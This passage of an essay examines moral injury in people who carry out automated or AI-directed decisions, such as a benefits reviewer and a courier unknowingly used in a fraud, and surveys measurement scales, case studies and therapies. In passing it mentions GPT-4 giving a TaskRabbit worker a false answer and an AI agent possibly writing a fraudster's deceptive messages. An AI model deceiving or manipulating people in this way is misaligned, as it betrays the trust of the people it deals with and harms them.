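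Sometimes the search will fail. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that an owner may die while the agent continues to operate, or may hide behind anonymous shell companies or decentralised networks. The paper recommends ways to hold the AI itself, or an entity associated with it, accountable. These measures could limit the damage and might compensate victims, but they would not give the courier an admission from a person who understands what they did to him. He can still be right that he lost a choice, even if he never finds anyone to accuse.

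### Whether a person should have to bear the decision

If taking part in harmful decisions burdens people so heavily, it might be kinder to let machines decide alone. Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that this is sometimes right. He defines a tragic choice as a conflict between obligations that no decision can fully resolve. For example, a doctor with time to save only one of two patients may choose well and still feel that she failed the other.

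People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that nothing was lost, by passing the choice to someone else, or by making it and living with the result. Danaher points out that passing it to another human only moves the burden. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatising material so that other users don't have to. Machines, as far as we can tell, feel no distress, so delegating to them could reduce the overall suffering. That reduction depends on accepting a responsibility gap, because insisting that a human take responsibility would put the burden back on a person.

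Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a choice does not reduce anyone's responsibility for it. Hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget answer for the result just as they would if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that choosing who decides is different from deciding. Two farmers may sensibly take a quarrel over a field to an arbitrator, but they do not make the arbitrator's decision. His reply is persuasive for the farmers, who chose the arbitrator and must live with the outcome. It is weaker for the hospital, where managers delegate the choice and patients who never agreed to this go without treatment.

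Coeckelbergh (2010) has a less hopeful view of tragedy in technical work. In *Moral Responsibility, Technology, and Experiences of the Tragic*, he discusses disasters such as the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, after which people tend to assign full responsibility to particular individuals or organisations. He argues that those involved usually act alongside many others, without full control or knowledge of the consequences. If that is the source of the tragedy, giving a decision to a machine may add one more thing they don't control.

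Danaher limits his proposal to tragic choices, and to systems that people have good reason to think reliable. He wants open discussion before anyone delegates, and suggests social insurance funds to compensate people for unexpected harm. The benefits office can't rely on his argument, because whether a claimant is entitled to her money usually has a right answer. The choice may be difficult, but it is seldom tragic. The office has also spared nobody, because it took the decision away from the reviewer but still has her approve it, which puts her in much the same position as the content moderators.

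Susienka argues that some decisions need a person to bear their moral weight, even if a machine would always decide correctly. She is concerned with doctors, judges and others who already have duties to the people they decide about. A defendant facing life in prison, or a patient who loses cover for a life-saving treatment, is owed what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect due to anyone simply as a person. Showing that respect requires someone who understands what the decision will do to that person's life and endorses the decision as their own. Susienka thinks a machine can't do this, partly because it has no self-consciousness and does not share our vulnerability. People who hand over such decisions also lose something, because they stop asking whether the rules they apply are good.

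She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones. Her argument shows that something is lost when nobody feels the moral weight of a decision, but not that this loss always matters more than accuracy. A mother who needs her benefits might reasonably prefer a correct decision from a machine to a wrongful refusal from an official who agonised over it. The argument is strongest where machine and official are about equally accurate, or where the decision depends partly on mercy or judgement.

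Susienka doubts that a human signature is enough, because people under pressure seldom override a machine, and someone who only reports its conclusion has not taken responsibility for it. The reviewer is in exactly this situation, and however conscientious she is, she has too little information to consider how a stopped payment will affect anyone. Danaher's argument would at best favour removing her from the process, while Susienka's would require the office to give a person the file and real authority to decide. On either view, the reviewer should not have to feel the full weight of choices she was never in a position to make.

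## Recognising moral injury

The reviewer may feel that weight anyway. If she sees a family on the news whose payments she stopped, she will probably feel sick about it, as most people would, and the feeling may fade in time. A clinician would start to suspect moral injury if, months later, she was avoiding her friends, struggling at work and convinced that she did not deserve a good life. Her guilt could be fitting in either case, but moral injury lasts longer and damages more of her life.

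### Injury without a knowing transgression

Neither the reviewer nor the courier knowingly did wrong, so any moral injury would have to come from what they found out later. They might learn what their actions had caused, or realise that someone they relied on had hidden it from them.

Together, the two definitions of moral injury cover both possibilities. Litz, Plouffe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Assessing the Syndrome of Moral Injury*, also reject the common assumption that a potentially morally injurious event must threaten somebody's life. A moral injury can therefore occur in a safe office or on a delivery round, if the stakes are high. They are probably high enough in an eviction, but not in photographing a shopfront.

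The courier's injury would begin with the discovery, so it matters a lot how he now describes the errand to himself. "I helped to rob people" and "somebody tricked me into moving a parcel" are both true. Litz and colleagues expected people to feel ashamed of their own transgressions and angry about other people's, and the courier could feel both shame and anger. An interviewer who asks only what he did may miss the anger.

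The courier learns of a particular fraud, but the reviewer may learn only that one recommendation in ten was wrong. We do not know whether learning a statistic can cause moral injury in the way that knowing a victim's face or name can.

### Whether a machine can betray

The philosopher Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that we rely on many things but can be betrayed only by those we trust. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in, he would have disappointed them without betraying them, because they relied on his habits, not his goodwill. On this view, the reviewer's software can't betray her when it fails, because it has no goodwill for her to rely on.

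Software that states in fluent sentences that it has checked a file invites something close to trust. The TaskRabbit worker who got a false answer from GPT-4 could understandably have felt betrayed. A clinician should take such a feeling seriously, because losing trust can harm a person whether or not "betrayal" is the right word for what happened.

An investigator's job is different: to find out who vouched for the system. Software in an office has only the authority that managers give it, so a betrayal in Shay's sense would have to come from them. If nobody knew about the errors, the reviewer was harmed by a failure rather than a betrayal, though she may still stop trusting the office. Devitt cites an argument that human-like interfaces make people feel less responsible and more willing to use the machine as a scapegoat when things go wrong. Blaming the machine might protect the reviewer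 from shame, but it would also protect her manager from questions.

### From an event to a score

Two questionnaires dominate the research, and people often confuse what they measure.

People completing the Moral Injury Events Scale, which William Nash and colleagues published in 2013, rate how far they agree with nine statements, such as "I saw things that were morally wrong". *Impact and Risk of Moral Injury Among Deployed Veterans* reports that the answers fall into two groups, perceived transgressions and perceived betrayals. Some statements describe an event and others describe being troubled by it, so the total mixes what happened with how much it troubles the person. The same study added up all nine answers and set its cut-off for high moral injury at the top quarter of its own sample, a method that would count about a quarter of any group as high, however well the group was doing.

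The scale is poorly suited to an unwitting participant. The courier could honestly deny that he "acted in ways that violated my own moral code or values" because he did not know what he was carrying, or honestly agree because he knows now. None of the statements covers learning later what an act meant. The betrayal statements refer to leaders, fellow service members and people outside the US military, so we could infer little about him from a low score.

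Litz and colleagues designed the Moral Injury Outcome Scale to measure lasting effects. They interviewed 72 serving soldiers and veterans, 64 clinicians and 12 chaplains across five countries, wrote about 300 statements and kept 14. Respondents think of their worst event and say whether it involved something they did or failed to do, something they saw, or somebody else's act that directly affected them. They can choose more than one. With that event in mind, they then rate each statement from 0 to 4 for the past month. Half the statements concern shame, such as "I am not the good person I thought I was", and half concern broken trust, such as "I have lost faith in humanity". Further questions ask about the effect on work, family, friendships and other parts of life.

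| | Events Scale | Outcome Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about | Violations and betrayals, and whether they trouble the person | Shame and lost trust in the past month |
| Length | 9 statements | 14 statements, total 0 to 56 |
| A high score suggests | The person believes that serious wrongs took place | The person is suffering in ways typical of moral injury |
| A score cannot show | Whether the person is injured | What caused the suffering, or whether anyone was at fault |

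Suppose the reviewer scores 34 in total, with 12 out of 28 for shame and 22 out of 28 for broken trust. *Association of potentially morally injurious events, moral injury and somatic symptoms*, a study of British veterans, notes that the scale has no threshold for identifying a case. *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, a study of Swedish veterans, reports that scores of 37 or above were associated with impaired functioning in an Australian sample, but cautions that this figure may not apply elsewhere. It also roughly classes scores of 14 to 28 as mild, 29 to 42 as moderate and 43 to 56 as severe. The reviewer would then have "moderate" symptoms but score below the 37 that suggests a probable moral injury.

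The guide's threshold for "mild" is low enough that somebody who disagrees with all 14 statements, choosing the second-lowest answer each time, reaches it with a score of 14. In the 2022 study, Canadian and American veterans recruited outside clinics averaged about 25, and Canadians with a history of treatment for stress injuries averaged 27. British veterans, also recruited outside clinics, averaged 33. The reviewer's 34 is higher than all of these averages, but the total evidently does not separate patients from other people very well. *Moral injury in animal care workers* refers to newer thresholds derived from norms. These show how unusual a score is in some reference group, but they do not show that the person can no longer cope.

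Her high score for broken trust is a reason to look at what her employer told her. *Validation of the Moral Injury Outcome Scale in acute care nurses* says that half of the scale captures feelings of betrayal, most often by people in positions of power. But people who score high on one half usually score high on the other, so the difference between her two scores is only a hint.

Depression could also explain part of her total. Litz and colleagues left statements typical of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder out of the scale, but they still expected scores to rise with both conditions. As of 2022, they had not tested whether the scale could distinguish moral injury from either one. They also acknowledged that earlier research relied on small convenience samples and mostly found very small effects that might not replicate.

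A clinician seeing the reviewer or the courier could therefore use the scale as one part of an interview:

1. Record what the person did and when, and separately when they learned what it was for.
2. Ask what they blame themselves for, and then who they think let them down.
3. Ask what has changed since the discovery. The scale covers only the past month, so it can't show what they were like before.
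4. Ask how they are managing at work, at home and with friends. Litz has argued that damage to functioning is what separates moral injury from lesser moral distress.
5. Check for depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and thoughts of suicide directly, whatever the score.

### What the psychiatric manual now lists

A clinician can record the result under the DSM-5-TR's widened category, "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem". According to Psychiatric Times' *Moral Injuries Make the DSM-5 and Nurses Get a Shout Out*, the category has the code Z65.8 and appears among "Other Conditions That May Be a Focus of Clinical Attention". The same chapter covers difficulties such as homelessness and trouble at work.

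The category is wider than moral injury. *Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem* (Mattson, VanderWeele and colleagues, 2025) defines moral problems in terms of transgressions of a person's moral identity, and includes moral dilemmas and moral distress as well as moral injury. The code in the reviewer's notes would therefore not show that she was injured or that her employer was responsible. To get compensation in England, for example, she would probably also need a diagnosis such as depression, because negligence law there generally compensates purely psychological harm only if it is a recognised psychiatric illness.

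### Private beliefs and a stretched concept

Some philosophers think the trouble with these scores comes from the concept itself. In *Critique of the standard model of moral injury*, Acampora, Munch-Jurisic and colleagues (2024) describe a "standard model" in which people hold moral beliefs, something happens that conflicts with them, and the conflict is so severe that it is traumatic. They object that this model puts morality entirely inside a person's head.

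One consequence is that moral injury can involve any moral belief. Suppose one of the reviewer's colleagues thinks that nobody should receive benefits, and is tormented by having to let payments continue. Her questionnaire answers could be the same as the reviewer's. A therapist can help both women without deciding whose beliefs are right, but an employer who wants to remove the cause has to decide, because removing the cause of the colleague's distress would mean stopping everyone's benefits.

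Acampora and colleagues also argue that the model does not explain why anyone gets hurt. People see their moral beliefs violated all the time, for instance in the news, and hardly any of them are injured. If a clash with one's beliefs caused the injury, they add, seeing those beliefs upheld should help to heal it, and it doesn't. This last argument is weaker, since many injuries don't heal when their cause is reversed.

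Their best evidence comes from soldiers who can't trace their injury to a single event. Bill Edmonds, an American Special Forces officer, advised Iraqi officers in Mosul in 2005 and watched how they treated prisoners, but he had no power to give orders. He felt the injury only years later and attributed it to "the slow accumulation of experiences and their cumulative effect". The reviewer's position is similar, because she is present at every decision and controls hardly any of them. If a questionnaire asks for her single worst event, she may have nothing to write down.

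Acampora and colleagues prefer to locate the injury in broken relationships with other people, though they admit that this is speculative. Half of the Outcome Scale already concerns other people, so their criticism applies more strongly to the Events Scale.

Critics also complain that researchers and commentators apply the term too widely. Besides soldiers and nurses, it now covers people who look after animals, and *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession* (Skeadas, Louie and Roberts, 2026) applies it to the staff who police online platforms. *Moral orienting systems*, a 2026 review that proposes redescribing moral injury as moral disorientation, finds a persistent tension in the field between measuring precisely and covering everything that matters.

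A platform employee could well suffer the same kind of harm as a soldier, so writers can reasonably use the term "moral injury" beyond the military. But they should not apply military figures to benefits staff or couriers. Skeadas and colleagues claim, without giving a source, that at least half of combat veterans show signs of moral injury. In the earlier studies that Litz and colleagues cite, only 24 to 40 per cent of deployed soldiers and combat veterans reported even an event that *could* cause it. The figures for such events also vary widely. In the 2022 study's own samples of volunteers, 69 per cent of Canadian and 78 per cent of American veterans reported one.

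### Two predictions about working with AI

Writers on autonomous weapons disagree about whether AI will cause fewer moral injuries or new ones. In *A Taste of Armageddon*, Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar argue that such weapons "could in principle" spare soldiers the burden of killing and so lower the risk of moral injury. Alexander presents them as believing that armies have a duty to replace soldiers with these weapons, but they are more cautious in their own summary, where they weigh moral injury against moral deskilling and find problematic trade-offs. Scharre only partly shares their view, because he also thinks that somebody ought to bear the moral burden of war.

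Alexander expects the opposite, based on his idea of moral enmeshment. Devitt reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the jobs armies give people. When soldiers kill civilians, armies tend to blame a few bad apples or soldiers who snapped under the strain. Devitt adds a third kind, "cooked" apples. These are decent people who take the blame or suffer a moral injury after an organisation puts them in positions where they can't act on their own judgement.

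She describes two ways in which AI could do this. An operator may become an "extreme moral witness" if legally required surveillance makes the humanity of the targets painfully vivid. Or the operator may become a moral crumple zone and suffer from carrying blame that belongs to a whole system. Her military example is the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The army punished 12 of the 16 personnel involved, with penalties including reprimands and removal from command, but never told the charity who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible. The example is imperfect because a general was among those involved and AI was not central to the case.

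Devitt also treats moral injury as an excessive sense of responsibility, the opposite vice to moral disengagement. That description fits a person who blames herself for a machine's mistake, but not someone injured by betrayal, who may feel no responsibility and be furious with whoever is responsible.

The predictions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses of machines. A machine that takes over a task completely might spare the person who used to do it from moral injury, but one that makes the choices and leaves a person to approve them, as in the benefits office, takes away her control while keeping her involved. Devitt herself thinks AI could prevent some moral injuries by warning soldiers that civilians have entered a target area.

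To test the predictions, researchers would have to compare people who decide for themselves, people who approve a machine's decisions and people whom a machine has replaced, and follow them for years. A short study could miss delayed effects. Alexander quotes the psychotherapist Edward Tick, who writes that troops who fight at a distance may not come to terms with it until long after their service.

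No published study appears to have measured moral injury in people who carried out an AI system's decisions. The officer cadets in the 2025 experiment by Salatino, Caspar and colleagues reported feeling less responsible when they worked with an AI, which gives slight support to the hopeful prediction. But they were in a simulation and knew nobody had died. The remaining evidence comes from people whose work resembles AI-directed action in some way.

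### Drone crews

Alexander notes that the only data on moral distress from new military technology come from the crews of remotely piloted aircraft, who kill people thousands of miles away and go home the same day.

In the best-known comparison, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber examined 12 mental health outcomes in 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who served in the US Air Force between 2003 and 2011 (Psychiatric News, 2013). Rates of diagnosis did not differ significantly between the two groups, and before adjustment both groups had lower rates than the Air Force as a whole.

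Records up to mid-2019 are less reassuring. They cover about 2,700 drone pilots, 13,400 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed, and 6,800 other drone crew members, such as sensor operators. After adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and deployments, drone pilots received mental or behavioural health diagnoses at 44 per cent of the rate in other Air Force jobs, and pilots of crewed aircraft at 31 per cent. The drone pilots' rate was therefore about 1.4 times that of the other pilots. The other drone crew members had roughly the same overall rate as other Air Force members, but a 32 per cent higher rate of post-traumatic stress disorder.

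These figures probably miss some cases, because a diagnosis bars a pilot from flying, at least for a time, which gives pilots a reason to keep quiet. Research on symptoms tends to show worse results. Air Force Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) cites a 2023 review that found more psychiatric symptoms overall in drone crews than in crews who fly aboard their aircraft. The review's lead author, Seth Norrholm, says drone crews may track one person for weeks, months or even years before a strike. Even so, most drone pilots do not have post-traumatic stress disorder. Devitt cites a 2019 study in which 6.15 per cent did.

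Neither the medical records nor that last figure measures moral injury, and a person can have a moral injury without having the disorder. *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* quotes someone who felt no fear but had been through "a soul-crushing experience". The US defence act for the 2026 fiscal year orders a study of drone crews and the intelligence staff who support them. SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare* reports that the act explicitly requires the study to assess moral injury.

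If Norrholm is right that closeness to the target causes moral injury, the reviewer and the courier should be at lower risk than a drone crew, because the reviewer sees only a name and a claim number and the courier sees only a parcel. Either of them could lose that protection once they meet a victim.

### Officials, nurses and drivers

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the closest civilian comparison for the reviewer. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used automated calculations to claim back welfare payments. The calculations spread a person's yearly income evenly across every fortnight, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. According to the court that approved a settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

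A royal commission that reported in 2023 took evidence from staff as well as victims. One of them, a compliance officer named Colleen Taylor, saw that the debts were wrong and wrote to the head of her department in early 2017. The scheme continued, and she left later that year. Her experience fits Shay's definition closely, since people in authority continued the scheme after a warning and did serious harm to poor families. But she recognised the errors as they happened, which the reviewer can't do from her screen. The commission collected testimony rather than questionnaire scores, so its report can't show what share of the staff suffered lasting harm.

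Nurses are also fully aware of the problem when an algorithm overrules them. In 2023 National Nurses United, an American union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses. About 24 per cent said that an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in their patients' best interest. Of those nurses, 31 per cent said they were not allowed to override it, and another 34 per cent needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. So about 7 per cent of all the nurses had faced advice they thought harmful and could not reject. The union campaigns on this issue, and its respondents may not be typical. The survey also counted situations that could cause moral injury, without measuring whether they did. Researchers could learn more by giving the Outcome Scale both to nurses who are allowed to override an algorithm and to nurses who are not.

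Drivers who kill someone through no fault of their own are closer to the courier, because they never meant to hurt anyone. In 1992 Richard Farmer and colleagues published a study of London Underground drivers whose trains had struck people on the track, most of whom were trying to kill themselves. A month afterwards, about 16 per cent of the drivers had post-traumatic stress disorder, about 40 per cent had another condition, such as depression or a phobia, and at least four in ten had no diagnosis.

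The distress can also last for decades. In 1977 an eight-year-old boy ran in front of Maryann Gray's car in Ohio and died. The police did not hold her responsible, but she hardly spoke of it in public until 2003. She later started a website for people who had accidentally killed or injured someone. Her case shows that people can suffer lasting distress without being at fault, but not how common this is, because people who recover quickly have less reason to start such a website.

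A driver also sees the death and may fear for his own life, so shock could account for much of what Farmer's team measured. The courier reads about his fraud weeks later, safely at home. If he develops the same symptoms, the discovery alone must have caused them, and none of these studies tests whether that is possible.

### Oak Ridge after Hiroshima

The wartime workers at Oak Ridge learned from the news about Hiroshima that they had helped make the atomic bomb. Nobody assessed them with anything like a modern moral injury scale, but some later described how they had felt.

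Many workers celebrated, because the news meant that the war would soon end and their brothers and boyfriends would come home. Ruth Huddleston, who had operated one of the machines that separated uranium, remembered being glad at first and then troubled that she had played a part in so many deaths. Denise Kiernan, who interviewed former workers for *The Girls of Atomic City* (2013), describes Dorothy Jones, whose brother had died at Pearl Harbor. When a stranger asked Jones many years later whether she was ashamed, she replied that they had killed her brother. Kiernan makes clear that Jones's feelings were more mixed than that answer suggests.

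These memories come from people who were willing to be interviewed, often more than sixty years later, so unknown numbers of both troubled and proud people may be missing. Still, the women had done similar work in the same secrecy and learned its purpose at about the same time, yet their reactions differed considerably. Those reactions seem to have depended partly on whether they thought the purpose was good. People across the country were also telling them that it was, and their neighbours had made the same discovery on the same day.

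Nobody will congratulate the courier on moving the proceeds of a fraud, and he may not know anyone else who has done it. But he has much less to come to terms with than the women, since his parcel held stolen money and their uranium destroyed a city.

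## Helping a person who learns what they took part in

When the courier tells a friend about the parcel, the friend will probably say it wasn't his fault. That is true, but it may not help, because he is troubled by having carried the money.

Clinicians treat exaggerated guilt differently from guilt over actual wrongdoing. *Treating posttraumatic stress disorder remotely with cognitive therapy for PTSD* describes an exercise that trauma therapists use to correct exaggerated guilt, in which the patient draws a pie chart of everything that contributed to the event. Treatments for people who did wrong instead help them to admit it, live with it and make amends.

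The courier caused harm without doing wrong, so neither approach fits him. A therapist who only corrects his guilt may seem to deny that he was involved, while one who helps him accept the guilt could convince him that he committed a crime. The pie chart may help him see how much the client and the platform contributed to the harm, but he will still have a share in it.

*A Controlled Trial of Adaptive Disclosure–Enhanced to Improve Functioning* (Litz, Yeterian and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "yes–but" from "yes–and" treatments. A "yes–but" therapist accepts that something terrible happened, then questions how responsible the patient was. A "yes–and" therapist accepts the patient's sense of responsibility and asks what would help repair things. The courier probably needs some of both approaches.

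### Trauma-Informed Guilt Reduction

This six-session therapy is mostly of the "yes–but" kind:

1. The therapist explains how guilt works after a trauma, including why people hold on to it. Suffering can seem like the only way left to show that they care about what happened.
2. The patient compares each guilty belief with what they knew and could do at the time.
3. The patient identifies the values behind the guilt and plans better ways to act on them.

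The second step is to look for four errors that the psychologist Edward Kubany described. *Exploring the impact on primary care mental health practitioners* applies them to staff who had lost a patient to suicide. The courier could make all four. He could assume that he knew then what he knows now ("The parcel was obviously suspicious"), take all or most of the responsibility ("I robbed those people"), forget the conditions under which he chose ("I had no good reason to take the job") and believe that he violated his own values ("I'm a thief").

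The method suits him well because he lacked the knowledge he now blames himself for ignoring. It suits the reviewer less well. If she could safely have asked how often the software was wrong and never did, some of her guilt is accurate, and a therapist should not argue her out of that part of it.

Changing such beliefs seems to help. *Changes in guilt cognitions mediate the effect of trauma-informed guilt reduction therapy* (2024) linked changes in patients' guilty beliefs to later improvement in their depression and PTSD. So the courier may benefit more from going through the messages and concluding for himself that it wasn't his fault than from hearing it from a friend.

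### Adaptive Disclosure

Litz and others designed Adaptive Disclosure for serving military personnel. Litz, Rusowicz-Orazem and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive disclosure, a combat-specific PTSD treatment, versus cognitive-processing therapy*, describe how it treats moral injury:

1. The patient recounts the event in detail, to bring out what it meant to them and what they have avoided admitting.
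2. They choose a compassionate and forgiving moral authority, such as a trusted relative, and tell that person in imagination what happened.
3. They say aloud how that person would react.
4. In later sessions, they say what that person would want them to do with their life now.
5. Between sessions, they do something that repairs harm or reconnects them with other people.

An enhanced version adds compassion meditation, a detailed plan for repair, and letters that the patient reads aloud.

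When the injury comes from a patient's own wrongdoing, the imagined moral authority often expresses alarm and disappointment but also urges the patient to make amends. When it comes from betrayal, the authority is more likely to express anger on the patient's behalf and a wish that the patient let good things happen to them again.

The courier might choose his grandmother. A therapist would have to be careful, because the script for wrongdoing could lead the courier to imagine her disappointed in him for something he didn't know he was doing. She might more reasonably be angry with the client, not him, and then ask him whether he wants to do anything for the people who lost money.

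### Impact of Killing

Shira Maguen and others developed a treatment called Impact of Killing for veterans distressed by having killed. In *Treatment for Moral Injury*, Burkman, Gloria and colleagues (2022) describe ten weekly sessions, preferably after some trauma therapy. The therapist first reviews what the patient has already tried and explains common reactions to killing. In the third and fourth sessions, the therapist and patient question beliefs that seem distorted, such as "I deserve to suffer for killing". From the fifth session, they stop disputing guilt that seems appropriate and work on accepting it.

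Many patients reject self-forgiveness at first because they think it means excusing what they did. The therapist asks them to define it and say whether they hold other people to the same standard. They then write letters, usually beginning with one to a person they killed, harmed or failed to save. In that letter they state the wrong they did and ask for forgiveness, but they don't send it. The treatment ends with a plan for making amends. If the person harmed is dead, or an apology would hurt them further, the patient can make a "living amends" by living according to the values that the act violated.

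The courier couldn't honestly write that first letter as instructed, because he has no wrong to confess. He could write to a fraud victim about what he carried, what he has since learned and what he wishes had happened. *Opening a Door to a New Life* (Purcell, Griffin and colleagues, 2018) begins with a quotation stating that a cure must involve the honesty to say "yes, I did this", and his letter would still meet that demand.

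### What the trials found

Researchers have tested all three treatments in randomised trials. *A clinical trial comparing trauma-informed guilt reduction therapy (TrIGR)* (2022) reports the trial of guilt reduction. Maguen, Gloria and colleagues published the newest trial, *Psychotherapy for Impact of Killing During War*, in *JAMA Psychiatry* in August 2026.

| Treatment | Participants | Comparison | Main results |
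|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt Reduction (2022) | 145 US veterans with guilt about an event on deployment | Supportive therapy in which patients chose the topics | 50% against 14% lost their PTSD diagnosis; quality of life did not change |
| Adaptive Disclosure (2021) | 122 US Marines and sailors with PTSD | Cognitive processing therapy, a standard PTSD treatment | About equal |
| Adaptive Disclosure, enhanced (2024) | 174 US veterans with PTSD | Present-centred therapy, which deals with current problems | 57% against 36% probably recovered in daily functioning; no lasting advantage |
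| Impact of Killing (2026) | 100 US veterans with PTSD | Present-centred therapy | Better on one of two main measures of functioning |

Guilt reduction has the most striking results, but it was compared with a loosely structured conversation. Trials of the other treatments tested whether they worked better than, or as well as, a therapy with its own method.

The evidence that Adaptive Disclosure is no worse than standard treatment is weak. The researchers needed about 200 participants but recruited 122, many of whom missed the final assessment. They had decided in advance that a difference of 10 points on a PTSD scale would matter, and the plausible differences ranged from about 10 points in one direction to 9.4 in the other. The enhanced version did better than the comparison treatment at the end of treatment, but not in the following months. The Military Health System's *Adaptive Disclosure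 for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2026) therefore makes no recommendation for or against Adaptive Disclosure.

In the 2026 trial, patients who had Impact of Killing improved by 3.5 points more than the comparison group on a 30-point scale of disability at work, at home and socially. The groups did not differ significantly on a broader measure of quality of life. Impact of Killing also reduced PTSD and moral injury symptoms more, and Angelo (2026) reports in *Treating Moral Injury* that the PTSD gains held at six months. Some participants were medics who could not save someone. They resemble the courier a little more than the other participants do, since they felt responsible for harm they had never intended, but unlike the courier, they knew at once that a patient had died.

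Walker, O'Donnell and Litz (2024) found no randomised trial with moral injury as its main outcome. The 2026 trial measured it only as a secondary outcome. So we know more about whether these therapies relieve PTSD, which the courier may not have, than about whether they relieve moral injury.

No published trial appears to have tested any of these treatments on people directed by AI, or on people who learned only afterwards what their actions were for. *Moral injury prevention and intervention* (Williamson, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 treatment studies, 12 of which involved military personnel or veterans. The other study gave a six-hour self-forgiveness workbook to 102 American students who had wronged somebody. The students condemned themselves less afterwards, but they had known what they were doing when they did wrong.

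### Giving the person a full account

A therapist can help the courier think about what he did, but can't tell him who the client was or whether the platform had received complaints. Only the organisations involved or the police can tell him that. If they don't, he is likely to guess, and may imagine the fraud was bigger than it was.

A useful account would cover what the person did, what resulted, what the system did, who chose or approved it, what those people knew at the time, and what remains unknown. The reviewer should hear how many of her approvals were wrong and whether the office has restored the payments. Her manager should state that she had no files and that the office set her pace, and he should say the same to claimants, journalists and any disciplinary panel. A private assurance will help her little if the office publicly blames "human error".

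Hospitals have the most experience of being open about such harm, though mainly with patients. The University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors and offering compensation in the early 2000s. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so openness may not explain the drop, but the figures don't support the fear that admitting errors leads to many more lawsuits.

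### Support from peers

In 2000 the physician Albert Wu called clinicians who make a serious error "second victims", the patient being the first. Susan Scott and colleagues at the University of Missouri later interviewed 31 such staff, many of whom kept replaying the event and feared the investigation. The university's hospital then set up three levels of support: immediate colleagues, trained peers, and professional counsellors. Scott's team estimated that about 60 per cent of staff would need only their colleagues' support and 10 per cent would need professional counselling.

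A support service will probably reach more people if it contacts them than if it gives them a phone number to call. The peer support team at Johns Hopkins Hospital received only about one call a month in its early days. Most evaluations of peer support programmes count calls or ask staff whether they were satisfied, which shows that people value the support but not that it prevents lasting injury.

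Some bereaved families object to the term "second victim" because it seems to treat the clinician's suffering as comparable to the patient's and to obscure who is accountable. An employer can support the reviewer without calling her a victim when it speaks to the families who lost their payments.

In groups for people who have accidentally killed someone, members can say "I did this too", which friends and most therapists cannot. Maryann Gray, who hit and killed a child who ran in front of her car, later started a website where people could read accounts by others who had accidentally killed someone. The Hyacinth Fellowship now runs online peer groups. There seem to be no controlled trials of such groups. The courier might also feel out of place among people mourning a death, or decide that his own distress is not worth mentioning.

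Other couriers the same client deceived would suit him better. The platform knows who they are and could offer to put him in touch with them. It should wait until everyone has given a statement, because witnesses who compare stories can alter one another's memories. A peer should warn him that their conversation may not be legally confidential.

### When help does harm

Employers sometimes send everyone to a group session straight after a bad event. Williamson and colleagues cite a review that found no clear advantage for any particular post-incident programme and linked generic debriefing to negative outcomes. In a British trial that Richard Mayou and colleagues published in 2000, road accident patients who had a single debriefing soon after the accident were doing worse three years later than those who had none. People should be able to talk early if they want to, but nobody should make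 them relive the event.

The office can also share facts too early. If it tells the reviewer that she wrongly cut off 400 families and a month later corrects this to 90, she may be troubled by the larger number for years and distrust the smaller one. Waiting until every fact is certain is no better, since she could first learn what happened from the news. The office can tell her what it has confirmed and what it is still checking, and set a date for the next conversation.

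An account that leaves out what managers knew is worse than merely incomplete, because the person may eventually find out why they left it out. Williamson and colleagues warn that staff may feel betrayed again if an organisation claims to have learned from an event but does not make the recommended changes.

Lawyers often prefer an apology that expresses sympathy but admits nothing. For *Apologies and Legal Settlement* (2003), Jennifer Robbennolt asked people to imagine that a cyclist had injured them and offered to settle. When the cyclist accepted responsibility, 73 per cent were inclined to take the offer, compared with 52 per cent when there was no apology and 35 per cent when the cyclist only expressed sympathy. The study was small and concerned an injury by a stranger, but the reviewer would probably also notice if her manager apologised only for her being upset and not for what he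 had done. The legal risk of apologising is also sometimes overstated. In England and Wales, the Compensation Act 2006 provides that an apology does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence.

Therapy can become a way for an office to avoid changing the work. If the office pays for six sessions and then returns the reviewer to the same screen at 120 claimants an hour, it has treated the problem as a weakness in her. Acampora and colleagues argue that a community upholds its moral norms partly by recognising when someone has violated them. Her therapist can't give that recognition on the office's behalf. She could reasonably refuse to return until the office changes the work, and a clinician shouldn't record that refusal as a symptom.

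### Helping the courier

The courier has no manager or colleagues, so whoever tells him about the fraud, probably the police or the platform, should do it in a conversation, not an automated message. They should explain whether he is a witness or a suspect. If he could be a suspect, he needs a lawyer before he discusses what he noticed about the parcel, even with a sympathetic caller from the platform.

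The platform should then tell him what the errands were for, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the messages (if it knows), and whether it had ignored earlier warnings about the client. It should also restore his rating if it suspended him, and keep his name out of any public statement.

His friends can acknowledge both that he carried the money and that somebody made sure he didn't know. They don't need to hurry him to a therapist, since he may feel bad for a few weeks and then recover. If he is still avoiding people or unable to work after a month or two, he should see a clinician. If he thinks of suicide, he should seek help immediately.

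That clinician could begin with the four errors that guilt reduction addresses, using the original listing and messages to show him what he could have known. If he then accepts that he is not to blame but is still distressed that he took part, the imagined conversation from Adaptive Disclosure might help. He should also have time to be angry with the client.

He may want to make amends even though he owes none. Giving the investigators a full statement could help the victims recover their money, and he could warn other couriers or give his fee to a charity for fraud victims. He shouldn't contact a victim without first asking, through the police or a victims' service, whether that person wants to hear from him. Something he can finish is best, because trying to make amends indefinitely could become another way of punishing himself.

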